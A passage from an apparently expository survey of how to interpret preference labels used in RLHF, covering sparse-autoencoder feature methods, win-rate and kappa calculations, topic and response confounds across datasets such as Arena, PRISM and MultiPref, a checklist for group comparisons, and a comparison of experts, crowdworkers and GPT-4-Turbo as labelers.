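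Because the researchers shuffle which response counts as A, the change is about w − (1 − w), or 2w − 1, where w is the share of comparisons between equally long responses that the response with the trait wins. The 19-point change for formatting on Arena therefore means that the formatted response wins about 59.5% of these comparisons, not 69%. For "refuses user's request", the change is −31 points, so the refusing response wins about 34.5%.

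The expression 2w − 1 is also Cohen's kappa with chance agreement at 0.5, so the win-rate change is close to the kappa in *Feedback Forensics* with length held fixed. Multiplying it by the share of pairs on which the feature is active gives something like strength. For refusals on Arena, that is −0.31 × 0.16, or −0.05. *Feedback Forensics* also reports −0.05, from a kappa of −0.75 and a relevance of 7%. Some of this agreement is luck, since the samples differ. The SAE feature is active on more than twice as many pairs as the trait annotator marked, presumably including many half-refusals, so its average effect is weaker.

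A feature with a small coefficient can have a large win-rate change. On Community Alignment, the average coefficient across annotators for "presents information in narrative prose, not as an itemized list" is −0.37, which by the calculation above lowers an even win probability to 41%. The reported win-rate change is −48 points. The feature is zero on 84% of pairs, which makes its standard deviation small relative to its active values. If the active values all had the same size a, the standard deviation would be a × √0.16 = 0.4a, and a flip from −a to +a would span five standard deviations. That flip would change the log-odds by 5 × −0.37 = −1.85, lowering the win probability from 71.6% to 28.4%, a drop of 43 points, close to the reported 48.

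Ranking features by coefficient therefore favors those that occur often, unlike ranking them by win-rate change. Movva and colleagues use the coefficient to choose each dataset's top features and the win-rate change to describe them.

### How well the features hold up

To test whether the features predict the labels, Movva and colleagues compared a regression on the 32 SAE features with a regression on the full embedding difference and with a reward model that they fine-tuned from a small Llama model. A larger Llama model did no better, so they treat the reward model's score as an estimate of the best achievable.

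| Dataset | SAE features (AUC) | Full embedding difference (AUC) | Reward model (AUC) | SAE's share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

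About two thirds of the average gap between the SAE and the reward model arises because the embeddings themselves predict less well than the reward model. Compressing their 1,536 numbers into about four active features adds another 0.03. The gap varies widely across datasets. On Arena, a few describable features predict votes almost as well as the reward model, but on HH-RLHF they miss most of what a reward model can learn. A trait's absence from the HH-RLHF feature list is therefore weak evidence that crowdworkers didn't care about it.

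A second check uses the explanations that some Community Alignment annotators wrote for their choices, which were not part of the SAE's input. For 5,000 pairs, Movva and colleagues asked a language model whether the explanation mentioned any of the pair's four active features. It did in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. If features match independently, an active feature matches about one explanation in five and a random inactive one about one in ten.

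The model had instructions to ignore direction in this check, so an annotator's praise for a list would count as a match for the feature "presents narrative prose, not lists". That is sensible here because the two are opposites, but a feature could also match when its estimated effect has the wrong sign. The result supports the claim that the features concern things annotators notice, but it doesn't show whether the regression estimates the direction of their effects correctly.

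In what they call a "sniff test", Movva and colleagues also asked three machine learning researchers from outside the team to review 47 features that predicted labels in five datasets. By the median rating, all 47 were clear enough to apply to a new response, and 41 (87%) would help someone trying to understand what people prefer. The raters judged the features' descriptions, so their ratings show that the descriptions are intelligible and plausible, but not that they accurately describe the underlying features.

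Finally, Movva and colleagues compared the SAE with Inverse Constitutional AI by taking each method's top ten features on each of five datasets and counting how many significantly predicted the labels with length held fixed. 43 of 50 SAE features did, compared with 28 of 50 principles. With both sets in one regression, 34 SAE features and 21 principles were significant. On Arena, the principles missed the preferences for formatting and for unsafe answers over refusals. They did better than the SAE features on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where 8 principles and 4 SAE features were significant in the joint regression.

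These counts somewhat favor the SAE because its features enter the regression as continuous values computed from the embedding, whereas a principle enters as a trait annotator's vote for one response, the other or neither. A feature, unlike a principle, can therefore predict the label through information that its name does not mention. Inverse Constitutional AI tends to find broad principles, such as a preference for direct and specific answers, while the SAE tends to find narrow features. Both contributed to the joint regression, so there is a case for running both.

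### Readable features or predictive ones

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) compared five ways of extracting features from embeddings. They combined 27,734 response pairs from Community Alignment, Arena and PRISM, and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash label all of them. They aimed to explain these AI judges' choices, so the scores below are not about human labels. Each method produced 32 features. A feature counted as readable if a trait annotator, given only its name, could identify the response with more of it at a rate significantly above chance.

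| Method | How it finds features | Readable features (of 32) | AUC for GPT-5.1 | AUC for Claude | AUC for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Main directions of the embedding differences | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SAE | The Movva method, without labels | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| SAE with selection | 128 features, of which a regression keeps the 32 that best predict the judge | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
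| Supervised PCA | Main directions inside a network trained to predict the judge | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised SAE | An SAE inside the same network | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The SAE gave more than four times as many readable features as PCA and lost at most 0.02 in AUC. Movva and colleagues had found nearly the same counts on human preference data, but Wedgwood and colleagues copied much of their procedure, so the two studies are not fully independent. SAE features are probably more readable because they are sparse. Almost every pair has some value on every principal component, so the five pairs with the highest values may have little else in common. An SAE feature is inactive on most pairs, and the pairs that activate it strongly tend to share a nameable trait.

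The supervised methods predict far better. For GPT-5.1, their gain over guessing is 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the best of the others, an improvement of 138%. For the other two judges, their gain is about twice that of the best other method. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the relation between embedding differences and the judges' choices is strongly nonlinear, meaning more complicated than a weighted sum. They may be right, but their supervised network also takes the prompt's embedding as input, which the other three methods do not, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the nonlinearity.

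Other recent work also suggests that adding up separate traits has limits. *JudgeProfile* (2026) models a judge as a set of weights on readable attributes, and full fine-tuning beat this model for three of four judges, possibly because judges weigh attributes differently depending on the request. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), a response's sentiment and its number of politeness markers have almost no correlation with being chosen (0.017 and −0.007), so a method that tests one feature at a time would discard both, but together they helped a model separate subtle cases.

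The choice of method depends on what the features are for. An ordinary reward model is enough for a developer who needs to score new responses, since the developer wants accurate predictions and has little use for named features. A supervised method is less suitable for comparing labelers because it fits its features to one labeler's choices, so two judges would get different sets. These would be hard to compare, as two constitutions are, and fewer of their entries would be readable. An SAE trained without labels gives every labeler the same 18 or 20 features, but they explain less of each labeler's choices.

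It still makes sense to train a reward model on the same labels and report its AUC next to that of the readable features. The gap shows how much of the labeler's behavior the comparison leaves out. For Wedgwood and colleagues, the gap would understate this, because they compute AUC from all 32 features, including the 14 they could not name. Selecting from 128 features, the compromise in the middle of their table, looks like a poor choice because it raised AUC by at most 0.02 and made some judges' features much harder to read.

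### Letting a language model propose the features

Two methods from the second half of 2026 use a language model to suggest features before any numerical step. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) have a model write reasons for choosing either option in a pair, condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and score the options on each one. A regression then finds the direction in embedding space that best matches the scores. Because the dimensions are named first, there is no need to interpret the direction afterwards.

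A model's ideas about why people choose may not cover how the options differ. For moral dilemmas, films and wines, the named dimensions captured 14 to 17% of the variation between options. For responses from language models, they captured 6%, which was 14% of what the same number of principal components could capture. Labelers may ignore most of this variation, but the result is still a reason to prefer features learned from the responses themselves when studying AI responses. The method did help predict people's choices in two preregistered experiments, one on dilemmas and one on films, with about 450 participants each, but Wojtowicz and colleagues ran no such experiment on AI responses.

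*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses no embeddings. A language model compares items two at a time and lists the features that distinguish them and which item is stronger on each. A second call groups different wordings of the same feature, and a statistical model then estimates every item's score on every feature. The statistical model assumes that the language model is more likely to mention a feature when the two items differ more on it, so leaving a feature out is evidence that the items differ little on it. Separate terms account for the language model's tendency to mention certain features and to favor whichever item comes first. The method discards features with unreliable scores.

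Arnaudo and colleagues planted known features in 200 synthetic cover letters and recovered every feature, while a strong model that read the letters in bulk missed some and merged others. They had made the planted features nearly independent of one another and of length. Real responses are harder to analyze because formatting, length and detail often occur together. The method also needs to compare each item with several others, so it suits essays on one assignment better than preference pairs, where each response is usually compared with only one other. It could be useful for auditing an AI judge, whose written reasons are easy to collect, though those reasons may not be what determined its choice.

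### Autoencoders inside a reward model

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are better known as a tool for looking inside language models, and several groups have used them to analyze what a reward model computes when it scores a response. These computations are at best an indirect record of what the labelers wanted. Movva and colleagues instead use SAEs to analyze how the responses in a dataset differ, then relate these differences to someone's labels.

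Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build such a model, which they call SARM. They train an SAE on the internal activations of a Llama model halfway through its layers, using 50 million sequences of general text. They then discard the later layers and compute the reward as a weighted sum of the SAE's features:

r = w_1·z_1 + w_2·z_2 + … + w_M·z_M

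The larger of their two models has about 65,000 features (M), of which about 190 can be active at once. GPT-4o describes features based on the texts that activate them. One feature, for example, responds to calculations and programming. Changing a feature's weight changes how much the model rewards it. Because the model takes both the prompt and the response as input, its features can depend on the question, while WIMHF's cannot.

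SARM requires training a new reward model. *SteerRM* (2026) avoids this by finding the features of an existing reward model that respond to formatting and suppressing them when the model scores a response. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, computes how closely each SAE feature inside a reward model aligns with the direction that raises the reward. It also notes that SAEs lose some information, so part of the reward remains unexplained even when every feature is included.

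A developer who wants to know what an assistant will learn from training should look at the reward model, since the assistant is trained on the reward model's scores and not directly on the labels. For comparing labelers, reward models add noise, because each labeler would need its own model and differences between the models could come from training as well as from the labels.

Either type of SAE can mislead if a simple surface property explains the result. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a model's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems. A selected subset of its features separated the two groups neatly and could have been mistaken for features of good reasoning.

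99% of the high-reward attempts but only 69% of the low-reward ones put their final answer in a box, and the high-reward attempts were also much longer. Three surface cues alone (length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning block) distinguished the groups with an AUC of 0.70, and a simple classifier based on word counts reached about 0.8. WIMHF controls for length but not for other surface cues, so similar checks would be prudent before interpreting a feature as a preference for quality.

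### What the features leave out

WIMHF does not use the prompts. Movva and colleagues found that adding them to the embeddings helped little on average, perhaps because responses often reveal the question, as when an answer begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000". On HH-RLHF, however, letting prompt and response interact raised the AUC of the regression on embeddings from 0.647 to 0.674. Without the prompt, the regression estimates one average effect for each feature across all questions. Community Alignment's annotators, for example, tended to reject responses that stress sustainability, apparently because these turned up in answers to questions about something else, such as what to wear to a formal event. The regression makes it look as if annotators disliked the topic, when they were probably objecting to its irrelevance.

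Movva and colleagues removed questions with a correct answer from every dataset, not just Arena, partly because embeddings probably don't capture whether an answer is right. Wedgwood and colleagues did the same. Neither study's results therefore show how much labelers care about correctness, which may be the most important thing they judge in a large share of real use. Both studies also dropped non-English conversations.

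Finally, a feature's association with labelers' choices doesn't show that it causes them. A newer method, *UNMASK* (2026), finds shortcuts in text classifiers and then tests whether they have a causal effect in a target model. On preference pairs from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, it found length, formatting and the wording of refusals without any hint to look for them, but there was no target model for the causal test. The result is a good sign for automatic discovery, but it doesn't show that any of these features would change a labeler's choice.

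Rewriting a response and asking for a new judgment gives stronger evidence. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a reward model's scores this way. It adds the supposedly rewarded behavior to the lower-scoring response, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and accepts the explanation only if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. Explanations that GPT-4o wrote after seeing both responses passed in 35 to 38% of cases. The best explanation model trained on the outcomes of such tests reached 48%. Some explanations may have failed because the rewriting changed more than the intended behavior.

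Reward models and AI judges can score any number of rewritten responses, so a team can easily test an SAE feature this way. Testing it on human annotators would require people to label the new versions. Arena's past visitors and Anthropic's early crowdworkers can no longer do that, so the only evidence for those groups is the association between the feature and their recorded choices.

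## Separating the labeler's effect from the prompts and the responses

Two groups of labelers with identical tastes can get different scores for the same trait if they saw different prompts or responses. Published strengths from Arena indicate roughly how large this difference can be.

### Identical tastes, different prompts

Findeis and colleagues sorted Arena conversations by topic with an automatic pipeline and measured trait strengths separately for three writing tasks. The table lists the five traits that differed most between tasks. The last two columns give the overall strengths for two hypothetical groups whose members vote exactly as Arena's voters do on each task but bring different mixes of prompts.

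| Trait | Emails | Résumés | Songs | Email group (80% emails, 20% songs) | Song group (20% emails, 80% songs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is more verbose | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Is more concise | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.056 | −0.076 |
| Uses more formal language | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.00 | −0.064 | −0.016 |
| Has more structured formatting | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.052 | 0.118 |
| Uses more personal pronouns | −0.10 | −0.04 | 0.07 | −0.066 | 0.036 |

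For verbosity, the calculation is

email group: 0.8 × (−0.03) + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.016
song group: 0.2 × (−0.03) + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.154

Strength is an average over pairs, so the overall strength is the average of the task strengths, weighted by each task's share of the prompts.

The two groups differ by 0.138 on verbosity, entirely because of the prompts. The largest gap between labelers on MultiPref was 0.08. On conciseness, the two groups have opposite signs, so a reader would conclude that one likes short answers and the other dislikes them.

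With two tasks, the artificial gap equals the difference in prompt shares times the difference in task strengths, which here is 0.6 × 0.23, or about 0.14. Real groups rarely differ as much as 80/20 and 20/80 splits of prompts, but a 35-percentage-point difference in the share of song prompts would produce a gap of 0.08. A 9-point difference would produce a gap of 0.02, the largest chance difference on MultiPref.

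A different prompt mix can also reverse a real difference. Suppose the email group's preference for verbose answers is 0.05 stronger than the song group's on both tasks. Its overall strength would be 0.066, less than half the song group's 0.154, so the email group would seem to care less about verbosity.

This hypothetical example shows how large the problem could be. Findeis and colleagues don't report how many conversations each task contains, and a task with only 100 conversations would have a standard error of up to 0.1. The table also shows the five of 40 traits with the largest spread, and picking the largest differences tends to exaggerate them. Researchers can check whether the prompt mix explains a real gap by comparing the groups within each topic. If the gap mostly disappears, the prompts were responsible.

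### Labelers who choose their own topics

When labelers write their own prompts, different groups can easily end up with different mixes of prompts, as in PRISM, where topics varied with age and gender. An apparent preference among older participants may therefore be due to the questions they ask.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes a larger and more recent collection with the same feature. Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, had 23,707 people in the UK and the US talk with two anonymous models about whatever mattered to them and say which was better. The report covers 51 models and 50,769 votes with a clear winner.

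The DeepSeek models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher among American participants, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher among British participants. Prolific describes this as Americans favoring substance and Britons favoring style.

Prolific mentions no adjustment for topic, although its results suggest that topic affects how people judge. Votes decided by the quality of sources were more common for coding and technical questions. Votes in which the trust rating contradicted the overall choice were more common for health, law, relationships and religion. If Americans asked more technical questions, they would favor the models that do well on those questions, even if people in both countries had the same tastes. Comparing the two countries within each topic would show whether this is happening.

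Labelers who write their own prompts affect the responses through their wording as well as their choice of topic. A participant who states an opinion in the prompt gives both models something to agree with, while one who asks a neutral question doesn't. Two people asking about the same topic can therefore see different amounts of flattery, and a comparison that matches only the topics would miss this.

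Whether researchers should remove the effect of topic depends on their question. The unadjusted figure is useful to a developer who wants an assistant that suits older users, because that developer should care about the questions older users ask. But it would be a mistake to apply the figure to older users' questions on other topics, or to present it as evidence that older people have different tastes.

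### What the responses allow labelers to reward

Comparisons across datasets can also go wrong when one set of responses varies more than another. Bold and italic text is a clear example. Findeis and colleagues report these figures for "uses more bold and italics text":

| Dataset | Share of pairs where the trait applies | Kappa | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 60% | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| PRISM | 2% | 0.35 | 0.01 |

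We can't learn much about how Arena's voters and PRISM's participants differ by comparing either the strength or the kappa of their preference for bold text. By strength, Arena's voters reward bold text eight times as much, mainly because PRISM's short answers seldom differ in bold text. By kappa, PRISM's participants reward it almost three times as much. Kappa is the fairer comparison in principle, but only about 160 of PRISM's roughly 8,000 conversations (2%) have answers that differ in bold text, so PRISM's kappa has a standard error of about 0.08. Those conversations are also unusual, since one model used formatting when most didn't.

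Reporting relevance alongside strength makes this problem visible, but relevance measures only whether two responses differ, not by how much. "Is more verbose" applies to 94% of PRISM pairs and 96% of Arena pairs, despite PRISM's 50-word limit. Labelers with the same taste for detail would probably show it more clearly when the answers differ by 300 words than when they differ by 15. Comparing the distributions of word-count differences would show whether the two datasets differ in this way.

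The choice of models in the pool also affects the results. Prolific used regressions to estimate how much sycophancy helps a response win votes, based on the difference in sycophancy between the two conversations. Over all votes, an increase of one standard deviation in this difference multiplied the odds of winning by 1.33, which raises an even chance to 57%. When the regression also included each model's overall strength, to separate the effect of sycophancy from that of general quality, the factor fell to 1.12, or 53%. About 60% of the first effect therefore came from differences between models.

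Prolific attributes the inflated figure to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but such models would make sycophancy look less rewarding than it is. The pooled figure would be too high only if stronger models were more sycophantic on average, yet Prolific reports that models relying on flattery rank near the bottom. The description or the estimate may be wrong, so the exact split is uncertain.

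The adjusted figure can also be too low. If a model wins partly because all its answers flatter the user, its strength score includes some of the reward for flattery. Either way, the apparent reward for sycophancy depends on the models in the comparison, so two groups who vote on different sets of models can appear to value flattery differently.

### Traits that occur together

Longer responses often have more headings and lists, so a labeler who cares only about length will seem to like formatting. Suppose that the longer response wins 60% of the time, that labelers ignore formatting, and that the more formatted response is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. The more formatted response then wins

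0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

of the time, which is a kappa of 0.12 for a trait that nobody noticed. In general, when both traits apply to every pair, the spurious kappa is the kappa for length times the kappa between the two traits, here 0.2 × 0.6. If another group with the same taste for length judges responses in which length and formatting are unrelated, its kappa for formatting will be zero. The two groups will then seem to disagree about formatting, when only their responses differed.

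Findeis and colleagues measured which traits go together by computing kappa between the trait annotator's votes on different traits, using pairs where both traits applied. Verbosity and conciseness opposed each other, as expected, and an avoidant tone went with refusing to answer. The five traits with the largest gaps between labelers on MultiPref are verbosity, conciseness, structured formatting, bold text and formal language. The first two describe the same property, and the next two are closely related, so the five gaps may amount to only one or two differences.

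Researchers can test whether one trait's apparent effect comes from another by putting both in the same regression. On Arena, Movva and colleagues found that avoiding sexual descriptions lowers a response's win rate by 14 points at equal length. Since a model that refuses also avoids sexual descriptions, the effect might only reflect voters' dislike of refusals. But it remained when the researchers added the refusal feature to the regression, and also when they dropped the 8.8% of pairs in which a response explicitly refused, so dislike of refusals doesn't fully explain it.

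Controlling for length alone is often not enough. In the reasoning attempts that Nagilla and colleagues studied, length separated high-reward from low-reward attempts with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.70 for all the surface cues together. Deleting the words and symbols that mark a final answer lowered a text classifier's AUC only from 0.84 to 0.83, because other words carried nearly the same information. Those labels came from an automatic reward and not from people, but in any text, surface properties related to the one researchers control for can still produce the apparent preference.

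### Rejected because it was off-topic

Labelers may reject a trait because it didn't belong in the answer, as apparently happened with sustainability in the Community Alignment dataset. Movva and colleagues estimate that emphasizing sustainability lowers a response's predicted win rate by 34 points when length is held constant. Indifference to the environment probably doesn't explain this, since 75% of the annotators identify as politically center or left-leaning.

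In the example pairs, the environmental theme had little to do with the question. A beginner who wanted to build a website got a response about the environmental impact of web hosting, and a question about the growth of remote work got an answer about emissions from commuting. Annotators chose the responses without the theme.

The other features on the same list support this reading. Responses also lost when they emphasized community ties (by 20 points), technological solutions (19) or an economic framing (14). A single political outlook seems unlikely to reject all of these along with sustainability. A dislike of answers that impose a theme on a practical question would explain the whole list. It would also fit the most rewarded trait in the table, which was giving concrete suggestions without turning the question into an ethical or social critique (36 points). The dataset's design could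 have made themed answers common, since a model that must produce diverse responses can attach a different value to each one.

Irrelevance is probably not the full explanation. Movva and colleagues found that the penalty varied significantly with political outlook and country, and also between individuals. They model individual effects as normally distributed, and for sustainability the mean is −0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.22, which implies that about one annotator in ten prefers responses that mention it. Some people may mind an off-topic remark less if they agree with it. Sustainability may also have been more relevant to the questions some groups asked.

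A more direct test would use a language model to mark whether sustainability is relevant to each prompt, then estimate the effect separately for relevant and irrelevant prompts. If the penalty disappears when sustainability is relevant, the annotators were judging relevance. Movva and colleagues relied on reading examples instead, so their explanation is plausible but untested. They warn that a reward model could learn the penalty and apply it to questions where sustainability matters.

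### The labeler's state

The comparisons so far treat a labeler's tastes as constant, but people may judge differently when tired or distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a framework for detecting this. They hypothesize that people who label under sustained strain come to favor responses that offer immediate comfort and strong validation before any advice.

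If a fraction f of labels comes from people in such a state, and the state changes their probability of choosing a response by δ, the average probability changes by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a response that would have won 50% of the time wins 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove this shift, which is 0.06 on the kappa scale, not far below the largest labeler gap on MultiPref.

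Shared working conditions also reduce how much information the labels contain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey statistics for people who come in clusters, such as the staff of one labeling company:

effective number of labelers = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of labelers (with one label each), n is the cluster size, and ρ measures how strongly judgments within a cluster resemble each other. With 1,000 labelers in clusters of 200 and ρ = 0.1, the labels contain as much information as those of about 48 independent people. The standard error of a strength could then be as high as 0.14, compared with 0.03 for 1,000 independent labels. Any shared influence, including common training or instructions, can have this effect, so it is a concern even if the hypothesis about distress is wrong.

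The paper proposes a design but has no data on preference labelers. Its values for f, δ and ρ are illustrative, and the evidence for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material. Only one of the five predictions directly concerns labelers' choices, namely that their preference for validating responses grows with cumulative exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires records that only companies hold.

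The other four predictions concern the behavior of finished models, which developers also shape through deliberate design, system prompts and later training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge these alternative explanations. They also note that interpreting the exposure test causally would require separating exposure from changes in the tasks, which is again the problem of the prompt mix.

If the effect exists, then with topic, model version and instructions held fixed, the same person's choices should drift during a session, or many people's choices should shift together after a change in working conditions. Testing this requires timestamps and a way to link labels to people, which HH-RLHF lacks. The hypothesis is a good reason to record this information, but until it is tested, it gives little reason to dismiss any particular finding.

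### Remedies, from strongest to weakest

In cross-annotation, both groups label the same pairs, so any difference in strength comes from the pairs on which they chose differently. Researchers can read those pairs to see what the two groups disagree about.

Cross-annotation results still depend on the chosen pairs. If two groups differ by 0.10 on emails and agree on everything else, a set with 20% emails will show a gap of 0.02. Cross-annotation also can't reveal preferences for traits that never vary between the responses, or identify which of two correlated traits caused a difference. If the groups worked under different instructions or conditions, it can't separate the effects of those from the effects of the groups' preferences.

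**Matching or reweighting by topic.** When groups labeled different prompts, researchers can compare only prompts that both groups asked about, or calculate what each group's strength would be with the same topic mix:

adjusted strength = w_1·s_1 + w_2·s_2 + … + w_k·s_k

Here s_1 to s_k are the group's strengths on each topic, and the weights w_1 to w_k are the same for both groups and add up to 1. With equal weights on emails and songs, the two hypothetical groups both score 0.085 on verbosity, so the artificial gap disappears. If the email group really is 0.05 higher on each task, the adjusted scores are 0.135 and 0.085, which differ by the correct 0.05.

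Reweighting can't help with topics that only one group raised. It also makes estimates noisier. If a group has 1,000 pairs but only 50 about songs, giving songs half the total weight raises the maximum standard error from about 0.03 to 0.07. Broad topics can hide differences, since one group's "emails" may be complaints and the other's invitations. The responses may also differ within a topic, especially if the groups used different models. If the groups disagree more on some topics than on others, the adjusted gap depends on the weights, so researchers should report them.

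**Interaction terms with prompt controls.** A regression can estimate whether a trait affects one group's choices more than another's while holding other factors fixed. To compare demographic groups in Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues fit one regression with the same trait effect for everyone and another that lets it vary by group:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + β·z + γ·x)
Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + (β + δ_g)·z + γ·x)

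As before, z is the feature and x is the difference in length. The new term δ_g is the difference between group g's effect and the overall effect β. A statistical test then checks whether the extra terms in the second regression improve its fit to the labels more than expected by chance.

This test controls for length but not for prompts, so a significant δ_g may still reflect what the group asked about. The regression also gives all groups the same length effect γ. If older annotators like long answers more than younger ones do, some of that difference could appear as a difference in how they view lists. A better version would let both effects vary:

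Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + (β + δ_g + η_t)·z + γ_g·x)

The term η_t allows the trait to matter more on some topics than on others, and γ_g gives each group its own length effect. Each demographic difference would then have to appear among people asking about the same topics.

The regression still can't separate the effect of group from the effect of topic if almost everyone who asks about a topic belongs to one group. It also can't adjust for prompt differences that the topic labels don't capture. The version above also assumes that the group difference is the same on every topic.

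Both regressions by Movva and colleagues treat each label as independent, although many annotators supplied dozens or hundreds of labels. They therefore probably overstate the statistical significance of conclusions about whole groups of people. Adding a separate effect for each annotator, as the researchers did when measuring how much individuals vary, would address this.

The simplest option is to report each group's principle strengths separately for each topic, as Findeis and colleagues did for writing tasks on Arena. Readers can then see whether a difference holds across topics or comes from one kind of prompt, without relying on a statistical model or a choice of weights.

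Comparing the two groups within each topic controls only for the prompt differences that the topic labels capture, and not for differences in the responses. It also increases the number of comparisons to 120 for 40 traits and three topics, and about six of those would pass a 5% significance test even if no real differences existed. Small topics are likely to produce the largest gaps by chance, so a large gap in one of them needs confirmation on new data.

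### Checklist for claims that "group A rewards X more than group B"

1. **Did both groups label the same pairs?** If not, the prompts and responses could explain the gap, and the claim needs evidence that they don't.
2. **Who wrote the prompts?** If labelers did, compare the groups' topics. For a rough estimate of the artificial gap, multiply the difference in a topic's share by the difference in the trait's strength between that topic and the others.
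3. **Did the responses differ in X equally often, and by similar amounts?** Look for relevance and kappa as well as strength, and for the list of models in each group's comparisons.
4. **Could another trait explain the gap?** Length and formatting are the usual suspects. Check that the effect remains when the analysis includes them, with a separate length effect for each group.
5. **Did X belong in the answers?** Read some of the pairs in which the response with X lost. An off-topic mention says little about how people judge X when they ask about it.
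6. **Did the same trait annotator, with the same prompt, measure both groups?** If not, a difference in accuracy between the annotators could look like a difference in taste.
7. **Does one group have weaker strengths on nearly every trait?** That may mean that its members had no clear preference, or chose less consistently. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) argues that researchers should distinguish the absence of preferences from real differences between people.
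8. **Is the gap larger than chance variation between two samples of the same group?** The answer should take account of the number of people as well as the number of labels, and of any employer, training or working conditions that they share.
9. **Does the gap hold within topics, and how many traits and topics did the researchers test?** A gap that appears in most topics is much better evidence than the largest of a hundred comparisons.

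## Comparing human annotators with AI judges

MultiPref allows the cleanest comparison between people and an AI judge because both labeled the same pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 227 annotators labeled 10,461 pairs, and that the experts among them have a graduate degree in the relevant field. The AI labels come from the April 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo.

### Experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo

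Findeis and colleagues split the expert labels into two samples, each with one label per pair, and did the same with the crowdworkers' labels. They measured the strength of each trait (agreement beyond chance, weighted by how often the trait applies) in all four samples and in GPT-4-Turbo's labels. The table shows the five traits that differed most.

| Trait | Experts, sample 1 | Experts, sample 2 | Crowdworkers, sample 1 | Crowdworkers, sample 2 | GPT-4-Turbo |
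|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is more verbose | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Has more structured formatting | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Uses more formal language | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Is more concise | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Has more bold or italic type | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Each principle has the same sign in every column, so experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo all reward the same things. The gaps between them are modest. For example, "is more verbose" applies to 96% of the pairs, and dividing its strengths by that share gives Cohen's kappa. These kappas imply that experts chose the more verbose response about 66% of the time, crowdworkers 69% and GPT-4-Turbo 70%.

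Findeis and colleagues interpret the table as showing that experts reward these traits least and the AI judge most. They suggest that AI judges may follow simpler rules than people do, that crowdworkers may follow simpler rules than experts, and that a list of simple traits captures simpler rules more easily.

Chance could explain part of the ordering, since two samples from the same type of labeler differ by up to 0.02. On verbosity and conciseness, the crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo nearly tie, while the experts differ from both by 0.05 to 0.07. On formal language and bold text, the experts and crowdworkers are within about 0.02 of each other on average, and GPT-4-Turbo is about 0.045 above the crowdworkers. Only structured formatting clearly separates all three groups, in steps of about 0.03.

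Replacing crowdworkers with this AI judge would therefore have left the reward for length unchanged and raised the reward for style. Rewarding length can make a model's outputs longer during training. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, 2025) trained a model to write research plans that another language model graded, and the plans became much longer. The researchers attributed this partly to the grader's bias and partly to rubrics that longer plans can satisfy more easily, and they had to impose a length limit.

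GPT-4-Turbo's column also comes from a single sample. The 0.02 figure describes variation among people, and nobody has measured how much GPT-4-Turbo's column would change if the model labeled the pairs again with different instructions or with the responses in the other order.

### Weaker preferences or noisier labels

Experts' strengths may be lower because experts care less about length and formatting, or because more of their labels vary for reasons unrelated to these traits. Suppose a group has the same tastes as the AI judge, but something unrelated reverses the label in a share e of pairs. Every strength is then multiplied by 1 − 2e, as it is when the trait annotator errs at random. With e = 0.1, the factor is 0.8. Replacing a fifth of the labels with coin tosses would have the same effect, since half of the tosses would match the original labels. The table multiplies GPT-4-Turbo's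 strengths by 0.8 and compares the results with the average of the two expert samples. The last two columns do the same for the crowdworkers, with a factor of 0.85.

| Trait | GPT-4-Turbo × 0.8 | Experts, average | Crowdworkers, average | Crowdworkers × 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is more verbose | 0.304 | 0.310 | 0.370 | 0.315 |
| Has more structured formatting | 0.232 | 0.225 | 0.255 | 0.217 |
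| Uses more formal language | 0.136 | 0.105 | 0.125 | 0.106 |
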